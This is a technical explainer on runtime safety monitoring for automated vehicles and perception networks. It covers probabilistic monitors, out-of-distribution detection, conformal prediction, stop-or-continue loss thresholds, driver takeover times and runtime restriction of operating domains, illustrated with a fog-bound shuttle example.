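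*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. The vehicle starts on the right and has a 50% chance of moving to the middle. The aircraft's vision system reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still on the right. After a report of "middle", the probability that the vehicle is there is 9/13, or 69%. The monitor then multiplies the probability of each state by the risk in that state, such as the chance of a crash within a set number of steps, and adds up the results.

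### When chance and unknown choices combine

This calculation needs a probability for everything that can happen, including what the driver of the maintenance vehicle decides to do. Often nobody knows the probability of such a decision. The shuttle could face the same problem if an engineer sometimes opens a sluice near the road. Suppose the chance of flooding is 20% with the sluice open and 1% with it closed. After one alarm, those chances rise to 82% and 15%, and a cautious monitor has to use 82%.

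The monitor could keep a list of possible states if the only unknowns were choices, or one belief (a probability for each state) if they were chance events. With both, it needs a separate belief for each possible sequence of choices, and ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 sequences. When the road can only be flooded or clear, the highest and lowest probabilities of flooding are enough. With more states, the monitor may need many more beliefs. Junges and colleagues constructed a family of models in which 2n + 1 states require 2ⁿ beliefs, so 41 states require about a million.

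Discarding the less alarming beliefs is unsafe, because later readings can turn one of them into the worst case. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor that rounds 1/4 down to zero would treat the next reading as impossible.

Their alternative makes a copy of the model for each time step so far and sends every path that contradicts a reading back to the start, which avoids listing the beliefs. The worst-case risk is then the highest probability of reaching a bad outcome in this enlarged model, which a standard optimization method can calculate in polynomial time. But the enlarged model grows with every reading.

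The tests allowed one second per reading. On an airport model with about 20,000 states, the monitor that tracked beliefs ran out of time on all 50 test records, while the alternative completed all 50. On another airport model of similar size, both completed every record, and tracking beliefs was faster for the first 100 readings. The choices in that second model had little effect on the beliefs, so few beliefs accumulated. Developers should therefore test both methods on their own model.

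### Learning the model from data

The flooding example also assumes somebody knows the 5% chance per minute. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* replaces each such probability with an interval learned from simulated runs. The monitor then reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals.

The paper measures caution against an ideal monitor M*, which knows the true probabilities and makes the best possible estimate from the readings. A monitor M is cautious if, for every sequence of readings τ:

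M(τ) ≥ M*(τ)

Caution is a weaker property than soundness. The ideal monitor would give a flooded road a risk of 15% after one alarm. A cautious monitor could give the same estimate and still miss the flood if its alarm threshold were 20%.

The interval monitor is guaranteed to be cautious whenever the true model lies within the intervals. The learning method makes the intervals converge to the true values as the data grow without limit, but it does not ensure that they contain those values when the data are finite. Suppose the interval for flooding starts at 1 to 99% and has the weight of ten observations. After 10,000 recorded minutes with 500 floods, the formula gives an interval of about 5.00 to 5.09%. The typical sampling error is 0.22 percentage points, so the true value could easily lie outside this interval. Developers who rely on the guarantee would need wider intervals.

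In the experiments, the learned monitors were still almost always cautious. The researchers used six main benchmarks with 101 to 21,520 states and repeated each method ten times. Excluding the two largest benchmarks, the interval monitor had a lower miss rate than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except in one version of a snakes-and-ladders game where the learner did not receive all the variables. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. An ordinary hidden Markov model, which uses single values instead of intervals, underestimated the risk for almost half of the test records in one robot benchmark.

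The researchers also compared it with two monitors that learn directly from data without a model of the system. One used regression, and the other used a neural network with conformal prediction, a method for putting margins around predictions. Both were less accurate, although the researchers point out that the conformal monitor's designers had intended it for systems without random behaviour. On a benchmark with 2,161 states, the approximate times were:

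| Monitor | Learning | Each risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hidden Markov model | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a shuttle that takes one reading a second. Scale is a more serious problem. None of the methods learned a reasonable monitor for the second-largest benchmark, which had 10,760 states, and learning did not finish within 12 hours on the full version of the largest. The interval method also requires developers to list the states and possible transitions in advance, so it cannot account for hazards they left out.

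### Checking a sensor that may be failing

The hidden state may be the condition of a sensor, such as mud on the camera lens. The vehicle cannot compare the camera's output with the truth, because it doesn't know which objects are really there. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four indirect checks:

- redundancy, such as comparing the camera with the lidar
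- domain knowledge, such as rejecting a result that breaks the laws of physics
- consistency over time, such as noticing that a parked car has vanished between two images
- the internal activity of the neural network that interprets the images

Each check can miss some problems. Dense fog can weaken the camera and the lidar together, so their agreement proves little. A frozen camera image is consistent over time, and mud that builds up over an hour may never cause a sudden change.

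Checks over time also cause delay. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a vision system that processes ten images a second and stops detecting an object. At 50 km/h the shuttle travels 1.4 m per image, so a check that needs ten images to confirm the fault leaves it 14 m less in which to stop.

A network's confidence is a poor check on whether an input resembles its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, the network assigned a probability of at least 95% to one digit.

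### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. A common method records the network's internal values on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces values far from them. This could reject many of the clothing pictures even if nobody had listed clothing as a hazard. Developers hope it will also reject images affected by smoke or glare.

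But a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* illustrates this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It correctly classified 93.7% of the original test images. When the researchers brightened the images by factors of two, three and four, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images could perfectly separate 1,000 original images from 1,000 images brightened by a factor of three and still miss 12% of the network's errors. It would reject all the brightened images, including 552 that the network classified correctly, and accept all the originals, including 63 that the network got wrong. Detecting unfamiliar images comes closer to detecting errors only when an image shows something that the network has no class for, such as a frog shown to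 a network that knows only cats and dogs, because the network is then bound to be wrong.

It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar. The paper therefore recommends judging monitors by whether they reject the network's wrong answers, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that training data often include examples the network gets wrong, so they are not a safe reference for this purpose. Removing those examples before training the monitor improves it.

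### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared monitoring of conditions, inputs and the model itself for a neural network that had to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network's operational design domain required clear daylight, no fog or rain, and an aircraft position and attitude within set limits. The images came without weather data, so the condition monitor could check only position and attitude.

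The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the image is). It rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. The model monitor checked values in the network's last layer before the output and rejected images whose values fell outside the ranges that had accompanied correct answers.

The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because the researchers required a close match to the runway's true outline. All figures are shares of the whole test set:

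| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But together they also rejected 40.8% of all images. They caught errors on 9.7% of the images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. Individually, the condition and input monitors were only slightly better than random rejection. The model monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection, which would have caught errors on 2.1% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

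The comparison is a little unfair to the condition monitor, which is meant to enforce the stated limits. It should reject an image taken when the aircraft is outside those limits, even if the network finds the runway.

The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the images. The condition monitor could not detect these changes, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. These are three of the 15 cases, again as shares of all images:

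| Change to the images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught / correct answers rejected | Model monitor: errors caught / correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

In strong fog, the input monitor rejected about 95% of the images. In effect, it detected the fog, which the specification excluded and no sensor measured, although it could not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. It worked much less well on frosted blur, presumably because that changes the four measured properties less. The model monitor missed most errors in all three cases. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that depends on the network's internal values, and they recommend filtering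 out unusual images first.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on the model. Researchers first identify which internal features the model relies on for its answers. During operation, the monitor discards an answer if those features are absent. Monitors of conditions and outputs might both accept a normal-looking image that produces a confident answer for the wrong reasons, but this check could catch it.

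### Linking uncertainty to the causes of risk

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. To estimate the epistemic part, which comes from a lack of training data, developers can train several networks and compare their answers, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) say that accurate estimates implicitly describe where the model works properly. But a single uncertainty figure doesn't show what caused the uncertainty or how dangerous a mistake would be.

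*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* describes a way to estimate how likely a self-parking car's vision system is to work correctly in the current conditions. Engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could lead to it. They link each event to operating conditions, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, which gives each event a probability that depends on its causes. The network also represents the completeness of the training data, the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout and the quality of the tests. During operation, the system enters the current conditions into the network to calculate this probability for the vision system.

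Suppose the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian if it detects the pedestrian too late or brakes too weakly. In dry weather the chances are 2% and 1%, and in rain they are 10% and 5%. If the two failures are independent once the weather is known, the total risk is:

- dry: 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0%
- rain: 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

Late detection contributes more to both totals, so better brakes alone would not solve the problem. Neither an unfamiliarity alarm nor a dropout estimate would reveal this.

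Experts supply the initial probabilities, and developers can later update them with simulation data. The researchers demonstrated the method in a driving simulator but did not measure whether its confidence figures matched the actual failure rate. Their measure of data completeness is also questionable because it divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the whole dataset. Adding sunny images would therefore lower the score for rain, even though no rainy images had been lost.

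The operating limits that the researchers derived from simulation also need checking. One published rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h under certain combinations of light, fog and sun angle. Another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if there is little rain. At 60 km/h in those conditions with no rain, the two rules would place the car both inside and outside its operating domain.

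### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin without assuming a normal distribution or any other shape. Suppose the shuttle forecasts the visibility ten seconds ahead. Its developers set the margin as follows:

1. They make one forecast on each of n trips that they did not use to train the forecasting program, and measure the actual visibility with an accurate instrument.
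2. They record how far the visibility fell short of each forecast and sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest.
3. For an accepted risk ε, they take the shortfall at position k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 trips and a 10% risk, k is 90. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 18 m, a forecast of 125 m means that visibility will be at least 107 m with a probability of at least 90%. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. The guarantee holds if the new trip comes from the same distribution as the 99 recorded ones. A hundred readings from one foggy evening would not replace separate trips, because their errors are related.

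Coverage is an average over trips, and it can be much lower in the conditions that matter most. Suppose 80% of trips are in clear air and 20% are in fog. If the margin is large enough on 98% of the clear trips but only 58% of the foggy ones, coverage is still 90%.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. This is why Christensen and colleagues' cut-off, calculated in the same way from held-back scenes, rejected far more permitted aircraft encounters than they intended. For the shuttle, the error would be dangerous if forecasts fell short by more in sleet than in ordinary fog.

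Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a robust version that allows for a limited change in conditions. They assume an upper bound on the statistical distance between the conditions in which developers collected the data and those in service. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If the total variation is at most δ, coverage can fall by at most δ, so developers can compensate by choosing a margin with coverage of 1 − ε + δ in the original conditions.

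The cost is a wider margin. With invented shortfalls for the shuttle's 99 trips, a forecast of 125 m and a target of 90% gives:

| Largest change allowed for (δ) | Position of the shortfall | Margin | Lowest visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90th | 18 m | 107 m |
| 5% | 95th | 24 m | 101 m |
| 9% | 99th | 40 m | 85 m |
| 10% | none | unlimited | no guarantee |

With an allowance of 9%, the shuttle can no longer establish that visibility will stay above 100 m. If the allowance is 10%, the method would need a margin that no error ever exceeds, and no one can derive such a margin from past data.

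Zhao and colleagues apply the method to rules about behaviour over time and to groups of drones, where one drone that ignores its normal controls can change how the whole group behaves. One version puts a margin around the predicted robustness score of the complete rule. Another puts margins around the individual conditions, so an operator can see which condition is likely to fail.

They acknowledge that the size of the change is often unknown in advance and treat the bound as a setting that developers can adjust. The shuttle's operator can check the bound only after passengers have made the trips, by comparing each forecast with the visibility ten seconds later. The guarantee allows the shortfall to exceed the 24 m margin on about ten of the next 100 trips. If it did so on 25, the conditions would almost certainly have changed by more than the assumed 5%.

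## When should the system continue, slow down, hand over or stop?

A monitor reports a verdict or a level of risk, and the vehicle has to act on it. The vehicle can mistakenly drive on when it is outside its operational design domain or mistakenly stop when it is inside. The best action depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Comparing expected losses

Suppose the shuttle's developers give each outcome a loss, in arbitrary units:

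| Action | Loss if inside the domain | Loss if outside |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 50 |
| Stop | 4 | 6 |

An unnecessary stop costs 4, mainly for the delay. A necessary one costs 6, because a stationary shuttle in thick fog is itself a hazard. If p is the probability of being outside the domain, the expected losses are:

continue: 50p

stop: 4(1 − p) + 6p = 4 + 2p

Stopping is better when 50p is greater than 4 + 2p, which means when p is above 4/48, or 8.3%. In general, stopping is better when:

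p > a / (a + b)

Here a is the extra loss from stopping when inside (4), and b is the extra loss from continuing when outside (50 − 6 = 44). This is the same rule as the earlier alarm threshold of 1/(1 + w), with w = 11 because a miss counts 11 times as much as a false alarm.

With a flat prior, a risk of 8.3% corresponds to a reading of about 110.4 m. At 110 m the risk is 9.1%, so the shuttle stops. This decision is close, since the expected loss is 4.6 for continuing and 4.2 for stopping. With the prior from fog records, the risk at 110 m is only 3.8%, so the shuttle continues, with an expected loss of 1.9 compared with 4.1 for stopping.

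The developers can also let the shuttle slow down, with a loss of 1 if it is inside the domain and 15 if it is outside. The expected loss is then 1 + 14p, and the best action depends on the risk as follows:

| Risk of being outside | Best action | Reading, with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.8% | continue | above 114.4 m |
| 2.8% to 25% | slow down | 105.1 to 114.4 m |
| above 25% | stop | below 105.1 m |

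At a reading of 110 m, the shuttle now slows down with either prior. It would do the same for any prior mean between 90 and 130 m, because the risk then lies between 3.8% and 14%. The developers therefore don't have to settle which prior is right, at least for this reading.

Slowing down also gives the shuttle time to measure again, which OIML lists as an alternative to accepting or rejecting immediately. If four readings average 110 m, the risk calculated with a flat prior falls from 9.1% to 5.9%. At that risk, a shuttle that could only continue or stop should continue.

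### Who sets the losses?

The decision depends only on the differences between the losses, and multiplying them all by ten would not change it, but somebody has to choose their relative sizes. OIML describes the choice of limits for accepting a measurement as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of being wrong. It calls the two kinds of mistake consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the people who usually bear them. Unnecessary stops cost the shuttle's operator money, while driving in thick fog mostly endangers passengers and pedestrians. An operator who chose the losses alone would therefore have a reason to set the loss of 50 too low.

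If the loss from continuing outside the domain were 500 instead of 50, the threshold between continuing and stopping would fall from 8.3% to 0.8%, and the shuttle would need a reading of 118 m instead of 110.4 m. A tenfold disagreement about harm moves the limit by less than 8 m because, when errors are normally distributed, the risk falls quickly as the reading increases. If the errors had heavier tails, the limit would move further. Developers who publish the losses let a regulator check this and see how much harm they were willing to risk, which a limit of 110.4 m alone doesn't show.

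A worst-case rule selects the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, so it needs no probabilities. The largest possible loss is 50 for continuing, 15 for slowing down and 6 for stopping, so the shuttle would stop at every undecided reading, even at 114 m, where the flat-prior risk is only 3%. This rule is preferable when nobody can defend a probability, the possible harm is irreversible and a safe stop is readily available. It is a poor choice for a shuttle that meets fog on most autumn evenings, because the shuttle would stop too often.

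A range of probabilities allows a compromise, in which the shuttle finds the highest expected loss for each action over the range and picks the action for which it is lowest. For risks from 3.8% to 14%, these losses are about 7 for continuing, 3 for slowing down and 4.3 for stopping, so the shuttle slows down. The compromise is still cautious, but it ignores risks that the evidence rules out.

### Guard bands

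The shuttle's threshold of 110.4 m for continuing or stopping includes a guard band of 10.4 m. Without a guard band, the decision at a reading of exactly 100 m could have a 50% chance of being wrong. A common default, which OIML takes from an industrial standard, is a guard band of two standard deviations. For the shuttle that is 15 m, which keeps the risk at or below 2.3% if the errors are normal and the prior is flat.

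The margin can also lie beyond the limit, as in OIML's example of speeding tickets. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard deviation of 2% of the speed it measures. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, officers should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more. Some speeding drivers will escape, but the officers accept this because they consider a false accusation worse.

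A wider guard band always reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Suppose the operator's records of foggy evenings are right, so that visibility has a mean of 130 m and a standard deviation of 20 m. In 1,000 such hours, visibility is below 100 m for about 67. The results for a shuttle that either drives or stops are:

| Lowest reading for driving | Hours driven below 100 m | Hours stopped unnecessarily |
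|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 14 | 27 |
| 110 m | 1.6 | 109 |
| 115 m | 0.3 | 175 |

A 10 m guard band avoids about 12 dangerous hours but gives up 82 safe ones. Widening the band from 10 m to 15 m avoids only 1.3 more dangerous hours and gives up about 65 more safe ones, or 50 for each dangerous hour avoided. Under the losses the developers assigned, a dangerous hour is only 11 times as bad as an hour of unnecessary stopping, so the 15 m band is too wide if the records are right.

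A ball-bearing manufacturer faces the same trade-off in another of OIML's examples. Of the bearings it makes, 4.2% wobble by more than the permitted 2 micrometres. Accepting only those that measure 1.7 micrometres or less reduces the bad bearings that pass inspection to 0.1% of production, but it also rejects good bearings amounting to 7.5% of production. Nearly two thirds of the rejected bearings are therefore good. The guide's text understates this proportion because it describes the 7.5% as a share of the rejected bearings, although its formula gives a share of all bearings made.

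### Leaving and re-entering

If the shuttle stopped below 110 m and set off again at 110 m, sensor noise could make it stop and start repeatedly in steady fog. Successive readings of 112, 109, 111, 108 and 113 m would make it stop twice and start twice in four seconds. The usual remedy is to set a second, higher limit for setting off again, which engineers call hysteresis. Household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

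The gap between the two limits has to be wide compared with the noise. The shared offset doesn't matter here, because it shifts every reading equally. The shuttle's noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 m. If its readings average 110 m and the limit for setting off is 13.5 m higher, a reading exceeds that limit by chance 0.13% of the time, or about once every 12 minutes at one reading a second.

Averaging the readings over a minute solves most of the remaining problem. It reduces the noise to about 0.6 m, so a gap of a few metres is enough to prevent switching caused by noise alone. The fog's own drift then determines how wide the gap should be. A parked shuttle can wait a minute for this average, but a moving one should not delay its decision to stop for that long. The developers might therefore average only a few readings to decide whether the shuttle has left the domain, and a full minute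 of readings to decide whether it has re-entered.

A drawback of using separate thresholds for stopping and setting off is that the same conditions can lead to different behaviour. If the shuttle stops below 110 m and sets off at 120 m, then at 115 m a parked shuttle waits while an identical one that never stopped keeps driving. The specified limit is 100 m for both.

### The time budget

Stopping or handing over takes time, and the fog can thicken meanwhile. If the vehicle must not cross the limit before it has finished responding, the steps have to fit into the time available:

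detection + warning and human response + fallback ≤ time until the limit

The shuttle has no driver, so it needs only detection and fallback. Its contracts allow one second for the monitor's report and ten for the stop. If visibility can fall by at most 5 m a second, it could fall by 55 m in those 11 seconds. With the error bound of 15 m, the shuttle would then have to start responding at a reading of 170 m. If visibility could fall by only 1 m a second, a reading of 126 m would be enough. Knowing how quickly fog forms could therefore help more than a better sensor.

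SAE International allows a vehicle to perform the fallback outside its domain, so the developers could accept a smaller margin. They would then have to test the stop in fog that reduces visibility to less than 100 m.

A Level 3 car also has to allow time for the driver to take over. Suppose it travels at 100 km/h, takes one second to detect that its domain is ending, and gives the driver ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, it brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 9.3 seconds. It covers 306 m before braking and 129 m while braking, so it needs information about the limit roughly 430 m in advance. A map can easily provide this for a motorway exit, but for a fog bank the car would probably need a report from the road operator.

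### How long do drivers take?

The driver's part, called the takeover time, is the hardest to predict. Researchers usually measure it from the request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Mean takeover times in the literature range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average is only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars may have been paying more attention than ordinary drivers would.

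The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a typical spread of a factor of 1.8 either way. About one driver in 110 would then need more than ten seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would predict about one in 9,000.

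In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, so conditions that make drivers slower to take over also make them less predictable. Takeover times were longer when people held a device or were doing something visual, and shorter when the situation was urgent or the request included sound or vibration. People were also quicker if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so laboratory results may underestimate takeover times for drivers who haven't had a request for months.

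Responding in time doesn't guarantee a safe manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a driving simulator. They did a memory task while the automated car travelled at 100 km/h on a motorway. The car asked them to take over seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead, and they had to change lanes. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and versions of the memory task.

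Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were less satisfied with how they had driven. Drivers performed best and perceived almost no risk when their buffer, the time left after they took control, was five to six seconds. A driver who responds after two of the seven seconds has a buffer of five.

This result doesn't show that giving a driver a longer buffer improves the takeover. Everyone had seven seconds to take over, so only people who responded within one or two seconds could have a buffer of five or six. They may have driven better because they were more alert or more skilled. An experiment that gave similar drivers different time budgets could separate these explanations. This experiment also could not test whether buffers longer than seven seconds cause harm.

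Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed budget with a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The buffer is 6.35 seconds for predictions up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds for longer ones. The adjusted budgets matched participants' stated preferences better than the fixed seven seconds did, reducing the average error by 13%, but nobody drove with them. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver expected to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one expected to need 3.1 seconds gets 8.40. A single buffer, or one that changes gradually, would avoid this.

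Giving drivers more time to take over may not always help. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget rises above the takeover time, but get worse when the budget is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review describes this pattern qualitatively and doesn't give a threshold in seconds.

### False alarms, misses and early warnings

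A guard band produces more false alarms, which could make drivers slower to respond to real ones. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 60 simulator drivers aged 20 to 30. Each 18-minute drive included 15 events, in which an obstacle might or might not appear. The car misclassified one, three or six events per drive, giving an accuracy of 93%, 80% or 60%.

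After a miss, drivers took about 0.41 seconds longer to respond to the next takeover. After a false alarm they responded 0.14 seconds faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. At the two lower levels of reliability, they also trusted a car more if it raised false alarms than if it missed obstacles. Drivers reacted later to an obstacle when the car gave no warning. The delay was longest, at 1.57 seconds, among drivers doing another task in the most reliable car, perhaps because they had come to rely on it.

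These results support a guard band, since they suggest that an occasional false alarm does less harm than a miss. However, an 18-minute drive can't show whether people would start to ignore the alarms after a year of commuting. The participants were also young and had no experience of automated driving, so the findings may not apply to older drivers or to people who know the system well.

A car can also alert the driver that it is uncertain before it asks for help. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) compared requests with and without a preparatory alert in an online simulation with 60 people. With the alert, participants rated the amount of notice and their own preparedness higher, and they understood the reason for the request better. Trust, fatigue and stress also affected them less. The alert made it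 only modestly easier to switch away from a very distracting task. Ratings in an online study are weaker evidence than measurements of how people drive.

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) measured how 32 people drove in a simulator as their car approached a motorway exit at the end of its operating domain. One design issued a single takeover request, while others used three stages: information, a warning and a command. With three stages, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental effort. Those who waited for the command before responding were among those who benefited most.

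The staged request resembles the standard and critical warnings of Ríos Insua and colleagues, described earlier. However, a motorway exit is at a known place, whereas in fog the visibility might often recover after the first message, so that no second message follows. Experiments on planned exits can't show how drivers would respond to many first messages that lead to nothing.

Developers can include the driver's reliability in the loss calculation. Suppose a Level 3 car has the same losses as the shuttle, and handing over has a loss of 2 if the car is inside its domain. If the car is outside, the loss is 8 if the driver responds in time and 50 otherwise. If 1% of drivers respond too late, the average loss outside is 8.4, and handing over is the best action when the risk of being outside is between 13% and 45%. If 20% respond too late, the average is 16.4, and slowing down is better than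 handing over at every risk level.

### When stopping is dangerous

The shuttle's loss of 6 for stopping in thick fog assumes that other drivers can avoid it. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 35 m to stop from 50 km/h, but 97 m from 100 km/h. With 95 m of visibility, the driver could stop before hitting a shuttle stationary in its lane on a city street, but not on a motorway.

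A vehicle's own braking can also create danger. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe earlier simulations, run by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the manoeuvre could be unsafe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues add that a minimal risk condition, SAE International's term for the state a fallback aims to reach, can still be too risky to count as safe.

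The losses for stopping should therefore depend on the place. Suppose that stopping on a fast road without a hard shoulder has a loss of 10 inside the domain and 30 outside it. Slowing down has losses of 1 and 15, so if those figures also hold on that road, slowing down is better however thick the fog is. The shuttle should then continue slowly to the next lay-by, although driving very slowly on a fast road has its own risks.

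*Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives two tests for continuing when conditions change. In its example, a car is following another on a motorway when worsening weather makes its previously safe distance too short. The first test is whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked hard. The second is how long it would need to restore a safe distance. If rain increases the required gap from 30 to 45 m, a car that travels 2 m/s slower than the one ahead needs 7.5 seconds to open the extra 15 m. If either result exceeds a set threshold, the car performs its fallback.

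Handing over to a remote operator is another alternative to stopping, but it can leave a vehicle without a fallback. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that reaches road works outside its domain and asks a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the vehicle, and its automated system wasn't designed for road works. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle has a dedicated system that can bring it to a minimal risk condition by itself. The proposal is conceptual, but it is right to limit where the vehicle may go by its fallback rather than by the radio network, because nobody can guarantee that a mobile connection will last.

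### Narrowing the domain during operation

A vehicle that can't operate safely throughout its operational design domain may still be able to operate safely in part of it. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) describes a vehicle that keeps a description of its domain in software and narrows the domain when a component fails or performs worse. The vehicle then stays within the remaining conditions, called the restricted operational domain, and may be able to finish its trip.

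Suppose a fault reduces the distance at which the shuttle's lidar detects a pedestrian from half the optical range to a third. In visibility of 100 m, the lidar then detects a pedestrian at 33 m instead of 50 m. The shuttle needs 46 m to stop from 50 km/h, but it can stop within 33 m from 41 km/h. A restricted domain with a maximum speed of 40 km/h would let it continue. Under the ordinary domain, its only options would be to stop at once or to drive too fast to stop within the lidar's reduced detection distance.

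The same method can deal with doubt about the visibility. The developers could test the shuttle at lower speeds in thicker fog and write a domain with two parts:

- up to 50 km/h if visibility is at least 100 m
- up to 30 km/h if visibility is at least 60 m

A reading of 110 m means visibility is between 95 and 125 m. This range is too wide to determine whether the shuttle is inside the first part, but it falls within the second, as long as the error bound also holds in the thicker fog. The shuttle would slow to 30 km/h, and its monitor could then report "inside" without a better sensor. Under the original specification, slowing down made a crash less harmful, but the shuttle might still have been outside its domain.

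Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate a speed limit for rain continuously instead of in steps. They find the speed v at which the stopping distance equals the distance D at which the lidar can detect an object:

(v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a = D

Here ρ is the response time, a is the maximum acceleration during that time, μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The obstacle is stationary. In the model, friction falls from 0.61 with no film of water to about 0.4 with a deep one. The vehicle also obeys the speed limit and stays below the speed at which its tyres would lose contact with the road.

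With a response time of one second, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.435, the maximum speed is 57 km/h for a lidar range of 50 m and 41 km/h for a range of 30 m. If the range is known only to be between 30 and 50 m, the vehicle should use the lower speed. The formula does not account for this uncertainty, and the rain intensity that determines both friction and lidar range is hard to measure.

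Other researchers have since extended the idea of a restricted domain. Brettin and colleagues describe work by Koopman and colleagues that divides a domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs, so that a vehicle can drive differently on dry and icy roads. Another group has applied both restricted domains and micro-ODDs to remotely driven trains. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues at DLR propose a similar scheme. If the brakes weaken, the vehicle looks for a lower speed or longer following distance that would make driving safe again, and performs its fallback only if it can't find one. They argue that this avoids stops in unknown or dangerous places.

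The evidence for these schemes is mostly that engineers can build them. Colwell's thesis on the same work, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle. The two-page proposal by Mut and colleagues contains no experiment. Each restricted domain also needs its own tests, and ten faults that can occur in any combination would produce 1,024 cases. Developers would probably have to group these cases, for example by using the same 30 km/h limit for every fault that shortens the lidar's range.

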